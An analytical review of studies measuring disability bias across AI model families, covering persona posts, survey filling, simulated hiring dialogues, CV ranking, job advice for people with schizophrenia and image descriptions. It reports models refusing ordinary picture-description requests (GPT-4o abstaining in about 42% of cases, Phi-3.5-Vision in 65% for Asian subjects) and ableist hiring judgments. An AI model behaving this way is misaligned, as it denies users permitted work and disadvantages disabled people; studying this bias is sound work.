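| Writer | Posts | Positive | Moderate depression | Severe depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 360 | 99.72% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 360 | Between the other two models | 0.28% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 360 | 96.39% | 4.17% | 0% |
| Reddit users | 1,250 | About 47% | 26.26% | 20.42% |

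In one post written by Gemini, the imagined autistic writer says, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". A real user of the autism forum describes being close to a meltdown at all times and not wanting to talk to anyone.

The percentages correspond to one negative post from GPT-4o-mini and 13 from Gemini. If both models were equally likely to write a negative post, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 audits, so the difference is probably real. But it is only 3 percentage points, which is small compared with the roughly 50-point difference between either model and the Reddit users.

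The gap between models looks larger in odds than in percentages, which have little room to differ near 100%. GPT-4o-mini wrote 359 positive posts for every negative one and Gemini about 27, a 13-fold difference. Gemini's odds are about 30 times those of the Reddit users. GPT-4o-mini wrote only one negative post, so the 13-fold figure is very uncertain, but it shows that two models can both be close to 100% positive without behaving identically.

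The depression scores suggest that Gemini and GPT-4o-mini differ when they write as a person with depression. *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2025), an earlier conference paper, notes that the models' posts showed signs of depression only when the prompt asked for a person with depression. Each model wrote 60 such posts, and the classifier flagged 15 of Gemini's (25%), one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. Averaging over all six kinds of prompt reduces the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini from 25 percentage points to 4. Even so, the classifier found no sign of depression in three quarters of the posts Gemini wrote as a depressed person.

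### Whether Reddit is a fair yardstick

People may turn to a disability forum mainly when something has gone wrong. One of the six forums is also specifically about depression, and it supplied 204 of the 1,250 posts, but it cannot account for most of the gap. About 663 of the Reddit posts were negative. Even if all 204 posts from the depression forum were among them, 459 of the remaining 1,046 (44%) would still be negative. By the same calculation, at least 36% of the other posts would still be flagged for signs of depression.

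The difference in genre is harder to dismiss. The prompts told the models to introduce themselves, and people introducing themselves in public tend to be upbeat. Many Reddit posts seem to have had another purpose. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums' own descriptions don't present them as places for complaints, but "advice" and "vent" are among the words that distinguish the Reddit posts from the models' posts. A fairer comparison would either use only Reddit posts in which users introduce themselves or have the models write forum posts about a problem.

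VADER also exaggerates the contrast, because of how it turns the sum S of a text's word ratings into a score:

score = S / √(S² + 15)

An S of 0.2 is enough to pass the 0.05 threshold for a positive post. Two moderately positive words with nothing to offset them might give an S of 4 and a score of 0.72. For a 200-word post, the label therefore depends on little more than whether the positive words outweigh the negative ones. This probably explains why only two of the Reddit posts were neutral. A calm question about pain after surgery, for example, could easily be labelled negative.

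A further problem is that the models' posts by a generic "person" were almost all positive too. On this measure, the disability effect is close to zero, and the models may simply be cheerful about everyone. To find out whether they idealise disabled people in particular, an auditor would need posts by real people without disabilities:

idealisation specific to disability = (M_d − P_d) − (M_n − P_n)

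M is the share of a model's posts that are positive, and P is the same share for posts by people. The subscript d marks disabled writers and n marks others. The study provides M_d, M_n and P_d. Bombieri and colleagues left out P_n because people rarely say that they are not disabled, which makes posts by non-disabled people hard to identify.

About 98% of the models' posts were positive for both disabled and non-disabled people, so any effect specific to disability depends entirely on the missing figure, the share of non-disabled people's own posts that are positive. If that share were 70%, the models would overstate positivity by 51 points for disabled people and 28 for others, a difference of 23 points. If it were 47%, the same as for disabled people, there would be no difference. The comparison with Reddit is good evidence that these models' posts are much more positive than what disabled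 people write on the forums, but weaker evidence that the models treat disability differently.

There are also doubts about asking a model to speak as a member of a group at all. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) used concreteness, specificity and negation to measure the level of abstraction in models' writing about stereotypes. Giving the model a persona had only a limited effect on the level of abstraction, and they warn that such prompts can spread stereotypes while seeming to give a marginalised group a voice. A post that a model writes as "a person with blindness" is evidence of how the model portrays blind people and shouldn't stand in for what blind people would say.

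### How mentioning a disability changes the words

Although the overall sentiment barely moved, the vocabulary did. Bombieri and colleagues used EmoLex, a list that links words to eight emotions, to compare each model's disability posts with its generic ones. The table shows the statistically significant changes:

| Emotion | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Less | Less | Less |
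| Anticipation | Less | Less | Less |
| Sadness | More | More | More |
| Anger | More | More | – |
| Trust | More | More | – |
| Fear | More | – | More |
| Surprise | – | Less | Less |
| Disgust | More | Less | More |

Disgust is the only emotion that moves in opposite directions in the two models. A dash for only one model does not establish that the models differ. Fear, for example, rises significantly only in GPT-4o-mini, but the change there may be just above the significance threshold and Gemini's just below it. Establishing that the models differ would require a test of the difference between the two changes.

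Some of the added sadness may come from the names of the conditions. EmoLex assigns emotions to "disability", "blindness", "palsy" and "depression", and a post by a blind person is likely to contain the word "blindness" whatever its mood. An auditor could check this by deleting the condition's name from every post before counting.

The team also looked for words that distinguish the disability posts from the generic ones. Those typical of the disability posts include "inclusive", "advocate", "proud" and "victory", while those typical of the generic posts include "career", "festival", "sunset" and "dinner". The disabled writers' posts often move from a challenge through personal growth to acceptance, whereas the generic posts mostly recount a single day. In one, the writer does yoga and laundry, works on a freelance project and eats pasta.

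The prompts partly explain this. One in six of the disability prompts asked for experiences related to the disability, which invites talk of barriers and advocacy. "Status" is among the words typical of generic posts, under the theme of work and career, but one of the neutral prompts already contained it. The missing dinners are harder to explain this way, because the other five activities, such as describing what the writer did that day, were the same in both conditions. But the word lists combine all three models' posts, so they cannot show whether one family does this more than another.

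### Filling in a survey as a disabled person

A survey restricts what a model can write but still requires it to invent a person. Bombieri and Rospocher (2025), in *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling*, told four models to pretend to be someone living in the US and answer multiple-choice questions about age, income, education, disability and so on. They ran the survey 200 times per model, each time in a new chat at temperature 1.0. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 3, both from Google; GPT-4o-mini; and OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AllenAI.

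The first round specified nothing about the person apart from living in the US:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different questionnaires in 200 runs | 10 | 22 | 7 | 75 |
| Most common income | $50,000–64,000 | $75,000–90,000 | $50,000–64,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Average life satisfaction | 7.97 | 8.00 | 7.40 | 8.06 |
| People reporting a disability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

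Every invented person was white and born in the US, and most worked full time in professional jobs. Their life satisfaction was well above the 5.96 that real Americans reported. At the 15% prevalence that Amplitude quotes, about 30 people in each set of 200 would have had a disability. The most common complete profile was nearly the same for all four models.

Which company developed a model explains little of the remaining variation. Google's Gemini and Gemma both invented mostly women, but the incomes Gemma gave the people it invented matched those from GPT-4o-mini. OLMo invented mostly men and was far less repetitive than the other models.

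Bombieri and Rospocher then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "You are a person with a disability" or "You are a woman". Of the six identities they tried, disability changed the answers most in all four models. In a later paper summarising the results, Bombieri and colleagues say that the disabled profiles had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction.

Those changes aren't necessarily stereotypes, because disabled people do have lower incomes on average and an accurate model would reflect that. Whether a model stereotypes depends on whether it lowers incomes too much and whether it describes nearly everyone as living the same life. Uniformity is a concern here, since 200 generic runs produced only 7 or 10 different questionnaires.

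GPT-4o-mini was tested in both this study and the study of social media posts. When it wrote posts as a disabled person, 359 of 360 were positive. In the survey, it was one of the four models whose answers as a disabled person indicated lower life satisfaction. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks differ in several ways and a "lower" score may still be fairly high on the scale. But anyone comparing GPT with Gemini would reach different conclusions about both depending on the task.

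Version names can also cause confusion. The survey study tested GPT-4o-mini, but its figures label the model "GPT-4o", and the later summary calls it "GPT-4". These are three different OpenAI models, so a reader who relied on the summary could attribute the results to GPT-4, a larger and older model that the study did not test.

### Why different families might write alike

Each model repeatedly produces the same few profiles when it invents survey respondents, and the most common profiles are similar across models. Each developer's model could have repeated a different stock character, so the similarity between models needs an explanation.

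Shared training text is one possible cause, and it seems the more likely one for a similar pattern in children's fiction. *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which six models left almost all female characters out of stories about animals. It seems unlikely that several developers each trained for this on purpose, but training on the same older stories could easily produce it.

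Cheerfulness is different, because developers do train for a pleasant tone. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that human ratings and safety training teach models to prefer positive text, while the sadder vocabulary comes from the web. They did not test either idea, but a simplified model of post-training shows how similar ratings could bring families together. In one common method, developers reward highly rated answers and penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

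p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Say that before this training model A writes an uplifting post 60% of the time and model B 40%. Both developers' raters give uplifting posts one extra point of reward, and β is 0.25. The odds of an uplifting post then rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, in both models. A ends up at 98.8% and B at 97.3%, so a gap of 20 points has shrunk to 1.5.

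However, A's odds are still 2.25 times B's after training, just as they were before. The difference is hard to see when both rates are near 100%, but it could reappear with a prompt that makes uplifting posts less likely. This may explain the results for the depression prompts, where Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were 25 points apart on the classifier. The gap could equally have arisen because the two companies trained their models differently on mental health.

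Auditors cannot tell these explanations apart using results from finished commercial models. They have a better chance with open models such as OLMo 2, which AllenAI publishes both before and after post-training. The earlier model has not learned to follow instructions, so an auditor could rewrite Bombieri and colleagues' prompts as openings for it to continue, then see at which stage the cheerfulness appears.

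## Simulated hiring and job advice

Simulated hiring brings out doubts about competence as well as praise because a recruiter, unlike someone writing a self-introduction, has to judge whether a person can do the job. In ABLEIST, the most detailed comparison of model families in this setting, Phutane and colleagues had six models write 2,820 conversations about job candidates.

### Two managers discuss a candidate

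Each prompt told the model that it was a recruiter tool and should present its thinking as a dialogue between two hiring managers, ending with the candidate's probability of success. The candidate was always 35, with five years' experience as either a schoolteacher or a software developer. The rest of the profile was a name and up to four facts about identity:

| Profiles | Number | Of which mention a disability |
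|---|---|---|
| Baseline ("Disability: none") | 1 | 0 |
| Disability only | 3 | 3 |
| Disability and gender | 9 | 9 |
| Nationality, in the United States | 8 | 6 |
| Caste, in India | 8 | 6 |
| Disability, gender and caste, in India | 18 | 18 |

The disabilities were blindness, cerebral palsy and autism. The two castes were Brahmin, at the top of the Hindu hierarchy, and Dalit, at the bottom. Each model wrote five dialogues per job for each of the 47 profiles, or 470 dialogues per model.

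A version of GPT-5 then checked each dialogue for eight harms: infantilisation, technoableism, one-size-fits-all ableism, anticipated ableism, ability saviorism, inspiration porn, superhuman talent and tokenism. A harm counted as present if it appeared even subtly. In one dialogue by Llama 3.1, a manager asks, "she's blind, how will she manage a classroom and interact with students?" In another, by Gemini, a manager says of an autistic developer, "We could be looking at someone who writes bug-free code."

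At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the dialogues about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of the baseline dialogues. Phutane and colleagues also report that some harms became 40 to 58 times more common, with tokenism rising by 5,833%. The tokenism figure cannot be an ordinary percentage increase. There were only 60 baseline dialogues, so the smallest possible share above zero is 1/60. A 5,833% rise from there would put tokenism in 99% of the disability-only dialogues, and it could not then rise by the further 42% that the same table reports when caste is added. The figure makes sense if no baseline dialogue contained tokenism and the calculation used 0.01 in place of zero. In that case, tokenism rose from 0% to 58% and, by the same reasoning, inspiration porn rose from 0% to 45%. Those are large effects, but the 58-fold increase is a result of substituting 0.01 for zero.

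### Similar totals, different faults

The table shows the share of each model's dialogues that contained each harm, using Phutane and colleagues' headings. The mean covers all eight harms, including two not shown.

| Model | Mean | Infantilisation | Technoableism | Anticipated ableism | Tokenism | Inspiration porn | Superhuman talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.654 | 0.341 | 0.678 | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.757 |
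| Gemini 2.5 | 0.735 | 0.812 | 0.982 | 0.743 | 0.500 | 0.445 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.739 | 0.850 | 1.000 | 0.906 | 0.413 | 0.300 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.773 | 0.588 | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.838 | 0.648 | 0.727 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.995 | 0.881 | 0.638 | 0.505 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.995 | 0.882 | 0.823 | 0.464 | 0.695 |

The mean scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini differ by only 4 points, but their scores differ by 34 points on tokenism and 20 on inspiration porn. GPT-4.1's managers more often value the candidate as a symbol and offer more unrequested help (0.958 against 0.766). Gemini's managers more often question the candidate's competence and treat everyone with the same disability as alike (0.972 against 0.801). Llama's managers go further in the same direction as Gemini's, with a great deal of doubt and the least flattery of the six models. Claude has the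 lowest mean score but the highest score for superhuman talent, so whether it is the least ableist depends on which harm matters most to the reader.

The headings of three columns are probably wrong, however. In their main text, Phutane and colleagues state that all of Llama's dialogues were infantilising, but in the table Llama has 0.850 for infantilisation and 1.000 for technoableism. Their figures for the rise from the baseline to the disability-only profiles point to the same mistake. Infantilisation rose by 288.1%. With 60 dialogues before and 180 after, the only counts that give this percentage are 14 and 163, and 163 out of 180 is 91%. The same calculation for the other two harms gives:

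| Harm | Share implied by the reported rise | Average of the column with that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Infantilisation | 91% | 71% |
| Technoableism | 83% | 92% |
| Anticipated ableism | 68% | 82% |

Adding gender, caste or nationality changed these shares by less than a tenth, so it cannot explain the mismatch. The numbers fit well if the "infantilisation" column contains anticipated ableism, the "technoableism" column contains infantilisation and the "anticipated ableism" column contains technoableism. Infantilisation would then appear in 68% of Claude's dialogues, 84% of GPT-4.1's and 98% of Gemini's, instead of 34%, 59% and 81%. One passage in the paper's appendix follows the printed headings, so the authors would have to settle the matter. The order of the three commercial models is the same either way, and the means do not change. But the infantilisation rates printed for GPT-4.1 and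 Gemini, 0.588 and 0.812, may actually be their rates of anticipated ableism.

### How far to trust the ranking

Chance is a lesser concern. The scores in the table fit whole-number counts out of 213 to 220 dialogues per model, which suggests that the scores cover only about half of the 470 dialogues. Even with samples of that size, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most 5 points. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini is about seven times that for tokenism and about four times for inspiration porn.

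Length could matter more. Because one remark is enough to mark a whole dialogue, a model that writes longer dialogues has more chances to be marked. If each exchange between the managers has a 10% chance of containing a given harm, the share of dialogues with that harm is

1 − 0.9^k

where k is the number of exchanges. With 8 exchanges this is 57%, and with 16 it is 81%. Two models with identical attitudes could thus be 24 points apart. But length should push all the harms in the same direction, and GPT-4.1 scores higher than Gemini on some and lower on others. This makes the finding that models differ in kind more credible than any ranking by the mean.

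The scores also don't isolate the effect of disability, because nobody has subtracted each model's baseline. This hardly matters for tokenism and inspiration porn if every model's baseline was zero, as the reported increases imply. It does matter for infantilisation, because 14 of the 60 baseline dialogues across the six models were infantilising. Each model contributed only ten of the 60, so the difference between two models' baselines has a standard error of up to 22 points, as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini under the printed headings.

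The baseline was not neutral either. Phutane and colleagues removed unspecified attributes such as gender from the prompt, because the models tended to comment on every line of a profile, but kept "Disability: none". The managers remarked that such a candidate would save the employer money on accommodations, and the judge counted some of these remarks as infantilisation or technoableism. Without that line, the baseline would probably contain fewer harms, which would make the measured effect of disability larger.

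More than half of the disability profiles (24 of 42) are set in India and specify a caste. The averages therefore reflect how models write about people such as blind Dalit women and autistic Brahmin men at least as much as how they write about disability alone. The extra identities also affected the models differently. Adding both gender and caste raised the combined score for tokenism, inspiration porn and superhuman talent by 15% in GPT-4.1, 30% in Gemini and 53% in OLMo 2. Only 30 dialogues per model involve a candidate whose profile specifies a disability and no other identity.

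All 2,820 dialogues come from one template, and the results varied even with the job used in it. Dialogues about candidates for teaching jobs contained more inspiration porn, tokenism and infantilisation than those about developers, often because a manager imagined what the candidate would mean to the pupils. The models might also rank differently with a template that doesn't have two managers chatting.

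It is unclear which Gemini model Phutane and colleagues tested. They name Gemini 2.5 Pro in their description of the method but 2.5 Flash in their tables and examples, and the revised paper of October 2026 still names both. Flash seems more likely, since the tables use the identifier "gemini-2.5-flash". The identifiers for Claude and DeepSeek, "claude-3-7-sonnet-latest" and "deepseek-chat", do not specify an exact version either.

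### "No disability" as a qualification

Remarks about savings on accommodations suggest that models favour candidates for not having a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*. They told five models to pick one of three candidates for a job, which was one of 16 used in the study. The candidates had the same name, gender, race and qualifications, and were listed in random order. On the application form's disability question, one had answered yes, one no, and one "I do not want to answer". A fair model would have picked each candidate a third of the time.

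All five models picked the candidate without a disability most often. The test statistics suggest that Qwen2.5-7B's choices were the most lopsided and Gemma 2 9B's the least, with GPT-4o-mini between them. Asked for its reasons, Mistral 7B wrote that answering "no" to the disability question suggests the candidate "has built a career without needing accommodations" and may be more confident. But the form's definition of disability included diabetes, migraine and past cancer, so a "yes" revealed very little about what the candidate could do.

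Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral selected the candidate who did not want to answer the disability question more often than the disabled candidate, whereas GPT-4o-mini selected the disabled candidate more often. With GPT-4o-mini, disclosing a disability lowered the chance of selection compared with answering "no", but raised it compared with refusing to answer. With Llama and Mistral, disclosure lowered the chance in both comparisons. Two auditors who chose different neutral profiles could therefore disagree about whether GPT-4o-mini discriminates against disabled applicants, even though both had measured correctly.

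Disclosing a disability also changed which races the models favoured. When all the candidates had a disability and only race differed, Gemma chose White candidates most often, although it had favoured Hispanic candidates when the profiles did not mention disability. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral shifted towards Black candidates. Kamruzzaman and Kim used three prompt wordings, but they averaged the results and the wordings are close paraphrases, so these findings depend on the template only slightly less than ABLEIST's do.

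### Jobs for people with schizophrenia

Disabled people, or clinicians acting on their behalf, may also ask a model which job to look for. In *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder* (2026), Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues used the hospital discharge summaries of 450 patients in Boston, aged 18 to 40, whose main diagnosis was schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. They told Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a career counsellor and recommend one specific job, and did this three times per patient. They did the same for 50 patients without a psychiatric diagnosis.

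The table groups similar titles among the ten most common recommendations in each condition. A dash means that no such title was in the top ten. The column "Gemini, told to vary" is from a rerun with one sentence added to the prompt.

| Type of job | Gemini, schizophrenia | Gemini, told to vary | Claude, schizophrenia | Gemini, controls | Claude, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library work | 17.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | – | – |
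| Data entry | 38.4% | 11.2% | 1.5% | 3.3% | – |
| Peer support | 5.0% | 3.5% | 16.7% | – | – |
| Customer service | – | 2.0% | – | 16.7% | 66.0% |
| Medical office work | – | – | – | 64.7% | 2.0% |

Both models recommended a handful of entry-level jobs to most patients with schizophrenia and to most controls. Gemini's most common job title made up 37% of its recommendations for patients with schizophrenia and 47% for controls, and Claude's made up 22% and 27%. Both models give repetitive career advice to hospital patients in general, but an auditor without a control group might have attributed the narrow range of jobs to the diagnosis.

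The diagnosis seems to affect the kind of job recommended. Claude recommended customer service jobs, where they would talk to people all day, for two thirds of the controls. For nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia, it recommended library jobs, often shelving books or processing materials. Both models usually recommended quiet workplaces, predictable routines and little social contact for these patients. They justified this by citing symptoms and seldom used a patient's education or work history, even when it included legal training.

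Some of this contrast could have other causes. Women made up 64% of the controls but 31% of the patients with schizophrenia, and Gemini seems to have recommended work as a medical secretary especially to women with an obstetric or gynaecological history. The prompt specified a job suitable for "potential workforce re-entry or accommodation needs", which encourages cautious recommendations. Discharge summaries also describe people at their most unwell and contain little about what they are good at.

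Low expectations are still hard to justify, given the job prospects of people with severe mental illness. Lange and colleagues cite trials of individual placement and support, a programme that helps people find ordinary paid jobs and continues to support them at work. About 50% to 65% of participants found such a job, compared with 15% to 25% of those who received standard services. The programme covers all kinds of occupations, but the two models hardly ever recommended professional or supervisory work.

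Suggesting a quiet job can be stereotyping or sensible advice, depending on the person. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, found a similar pattern in advice to autistic users. They asked six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to settle dilemmas such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day. When the user mentioned being autistic, most models more often recommended avoiding social events and confrontations. Some of the 11 autistic people they interviewed found this affirming, while others called it infantilising.

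Wohn and colleagues also had users explicitly state the stereotypical trait or its opposite. This shows whether a model treats "I'm autistic" as meaning "I'm introverted". The same check would work for job advice. If a patient's file listed working with the public as something he enjoyed and the model still recommended a job shelving books, it would be hard to call the recommendation personalized.

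The clearest difference between Gemini and Claude is in peer support, in which people use their own experience of mental illness to help other patients. Claude recommended it about three times as often. This may reflect well on Claude, since the job treats experience of illness as expertise, but the job also makes the diagnosis the person's main qualification. Lange and colleagues had each model analyse the reasoning in its own recommendations, so their account of how the models' reasoning differs is less reliable than their counts of recommended jobs.

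### An instruction can matter as much as the model

In the rerun, Lange and colleagues told Gemini to "vary the job type and industry across different cases". Each prompt contained only one patient, so Gemini had no access to its recommendations for the others. Its recommendations stayed about as repetitive as before but shifted to different jobs, with library work rising by 30 points and data entry falling by 27. Claude had recommended library work 29 points more often than Gemini before the change, but the two were within a point of each other afterwards. One added sentence in the prompt therefore removed most of the first run's apparent contrast between a Gemini preference for data entry and a Claude preference for library work. The difference in how often they recommended peer support remained.

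*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), an earlier study by Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, shows how an instruction about disability can affect CV ranking. The team gave GPT-4 two versions of a graduate student's CV and asked it to rank them for a real research job. One version had four extra items related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. These items should have helped, and in the team's checks GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

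The team then repeated the test with a custom version of GPT-4. Its standing instructions told it to show a deep understanding of disability justice, to be aware that disabled people are underrepresented in the workforce and to advocate for fair hiring. The team calls this training, but only the instructions changed, and the underlying model was the same. The table shows how many times out of ten each version put the CV with the extra items first:

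| Disability named in the CV | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

If GPT-4 had chosen at random, the CV with the extra items would have come first about 30 times, and 15 or fewer would have been very unlikely. With two identical CVs, GPT-4 declared a tie in seven of ten trials, so it was not entirely consistent. In its explanations, it often described the disability CV as narrower, although the research experience was the same. It used the word "research" 493 times about the disability CVs and 664 times about the others. It called only the disability CVs "commendable", usually just before a criticism.

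The instructions raised the share of first places from 25% to 62%. This 37-point effect (standard error about 8) is slightly larger than the 34-point gap in tokenism between GPT-4.1 and Gemini in ABLEIST, and about twice the 17-point gap between the highest and lowest means. However, the first figure measures rankings, while the others measure remarks in a dialogue. The schizophrenia study allows a fairer comparison because the task, patients and outcome were the same, and there the extra sentence mattered about as much as the choice of model. A direct comparison would require testing several model families with and without an instruction about disability, which neither the ranking study nor ABLEIST did.

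The screening tools that employers buy combine a model with someone's instructions. On this evidence, two tools built on the same GPT model could differ as much in how they treat disabled applicants as a tool built on GPT and one built on Gemini.

A higher rate of first places also doesn't necessarily show better judgment, because the CV with the extra items was the stronger one. A fair screener and one that favoured any mention of disability would both put it first. To distinguish them, an auditor would need trials in which the disabled candidate was the weaker one. The effect of the instructions also varied between candidates, raising first places from one to nine for the deaf candidate but making no difference for the candidate with depression.

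## Describing and generating images

When a model describes a photograph, an auditor can in principle detect anything it adds by checking the description against the picture, which isn't possible with a story about an invented character. In January 2026 Panda and colleagues used this approach to test 15 vision-language models, which take a picture and a prompt and reply in text. They measured "interpretive fidelity", their term for how closely a description keeps to the visible evidence, and to accepted standards for writing about disability, when the prompt mentions a disability.

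In the example of the office worker, even the description of the room became less accurate once the prompt mentioned a possible mental health disorder. The workspace, first described as calm, was now described as sparse, with lighting that "may reflect emotional strain", whereas a trained annotator would describe only what is visible.

The team used 200 realistic synthetic pictures of people at work and in everyday life. Each model described every picture once with a neutral prompt and nine times with prompts that each named one of AccessEval's disability categories, which gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model. Only the prompts mentioned disability, and the temperature was zero. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the descriptions in each pair for inferences that the neutral description did not support, stereotypes such as "brave", pitying or deficit-based framing, and abstention, meaning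 a full or partial refusal to describe the person.

| Model | Unsupported inference | Abstention | Stereotype | Pity or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.06% | 22.28% | 2.78% | 2.72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.94% | 2.11% | 4.06% | 4.06% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37.06% | 0.67% | 1.67% | 1.72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.06% | 0.17% | 0.22% | 0.39% |
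| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.83% | 34.83% | 0.22% | 0.33% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.28% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

The two GPT models, which OpenAI released two months apart, differ by 42 points on unsupported inference, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini differ by 4. Descriptions of the same picture tend to be similar, but even if each of the 200 pictures counted as only one observation, the standard error of a difference would be at most 5 points. Chance cannot explain the 42-point gap, but it could explain the 4-point one. Google's two models, Gemini and the small open-weight Gemma, are even further apart than OpenAI's, and the two Claude versions are the only models from the same company with similar scores.

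The audit also seems to have accidentally compared a model with itself. Two of its entries appear to be Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, one run through the company's interface and the other on the team's own machines. The rate of unsupported inference was 62% through the interface and 75% on the local copy, while the abstention rate was 0.06% through the interface and 12% on the local copy. If these are the same model, how an auditor runs a model can matter more than the choice between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and the two Claude models, which are within 8 points of each other.

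Open stereotyping was rare, whereas almost every simulated hiring conversation about a disabled candidate contained at least one harm. Models have less occasion to express admiration for someone when describing a picture than when discussing whether to hire them. To check the judge, two people reviewed only 120 descriptions, all from five open-weight models and all about vision impairment. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with theirs on unsupported inference (a kappa of 0.72), but nobody made the same check for GPT, Gemini or Claude.

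### What "may have" asks for

Grok 4 treated the words "considering they may have" as an instruction to look for signs of a condition. Given a picture of a young woman reading in a library, it said it would "incorporate the query's request" and consider possible disorders hypothetically. It then discussed anxiety, depression, autism, ADHD and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and its description grew from 94 words to 929. Gemini 2.5 Flash, shown a man holding papers in an empty warehouse, speculated about how the glare and echoes might overwhelm someone with a sensory processing disorder.

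These replies are poor descriptions, but the models may have been following the prompt as much as showing prejudice. The audit had no control prompt, such as "considering they may be left-handed", to separate the two. If models reported signs of left-handedness in half the pictures, much of the measured disability effect would come from the prompt's wording.

It did have a second prompt that bears on the objection. This one still told the model that the person may have a disability, but added that the description should be factual and neutral, without assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments. Unsupported inference fell sharply:

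| Model | Original prompt | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.06% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.94% | 1.33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.06% | 4.00% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.83% | 11.89% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.28% | 31.94% |

The words "may have" therefore don't force a model to speculate. But the drop also suggests that many models speculated because the first prompt left the task unclear. The new sentence describes almost exactly the faults that the judge looks for, so some improvement was to be expected. It lowered Gemini's rate by 40 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 35, which reversed their order because they had started only 2 points apart.

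The GPT-4o-mini result needs checking. Its row in the published results is almost identical to GPT-4o's, and the Regard and length scores match to two decimal places, although the two models had behaved very differently before. This could be a copying error, or the team may have queried the same model twice.

The audit's word-based scores are harder to use. They apply AccessEval's degradation formula and can penalise a careful reply. When asked about a man in overalls who might have a hearing impairment, Mistral Small 3.1 described him and then said that nothing visible indicated an impairment. VADER's measure of the share of positive language fell from 0.189 to 0.032, partly because the neutral explanation diluted the positive words. The published figures also conflict. GPT-4o's VADER degradation rate is 86% in the main results but 29% at the same threshold in the check of different thresholds.

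### Counting the answers that never came

GPT-4o's 2.72% looks like the best result in the audit, but a model that refuses to describe someone can hardly draw unsupported conclusions about them. To see how a model writes when it does answer, an auditor can divide by the answers that remain:

conditional rate = unsupported inference / (1 − abstention)

For GPT-4o this is 0.0272 / 0.5833, or about 4.7%. In numbers of descriptions, the calculation looks like this:

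| Model | Unsupported inferences | Abstentions | Remaining answers | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 750 | 1,050 | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 811 | 401 | 1,399 | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 737 | 38 | 1,762 | 41.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 703 | 3 | 1,797 | 39.1% |

GPT-4o still has by far the lowest rate, but the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini is now 16 points instead of 4. These two had looked similar partly because GPT-4o-mini answered less often.

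The calculation assumes that no description received both labels. But abstentions include partial refusals, so a model could decline to discuss a condition and still speculate about the person. If all 401 of GPT-4o-mini's abstentions also contained an unsupported inference, only 410 of its remaining 1,399 answers (29%) would. Its true figure is therefore between 29% and 58%, while Gemini's is between 40% and 42%. The published totals do not show how many descriptions received both labels, so it is unclear which model speculates more when it answers.

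The abstention rates also seem to be net figures, because the average for vision impairment across all models is −1.87%, and a simple share can't be negative. They are apparently refusals of the disability prompt minus refusals of the neutral prompt. If so, there were at least as many abstentions as the table shows, and the conditional rates above are minimums, as long as the labels don't overlap. Models do refuse ordinary requests about people in pictures. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) audited six vision-language models on race and other topics and found that Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of queries about pictures of Asian people, while the other models answered normally.

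A conditional rate can still mislead if a model refuses the prompts on which it would have done worst. GPT-4o would have reached Gemini's total of 737 unsupported inferences only if 688 of GPT-4o's 750 missing answers (92%) had contained one. That seems unlikely, so GPT-4o probably does speculate less than Gemini, though it is much harder to say by how much.

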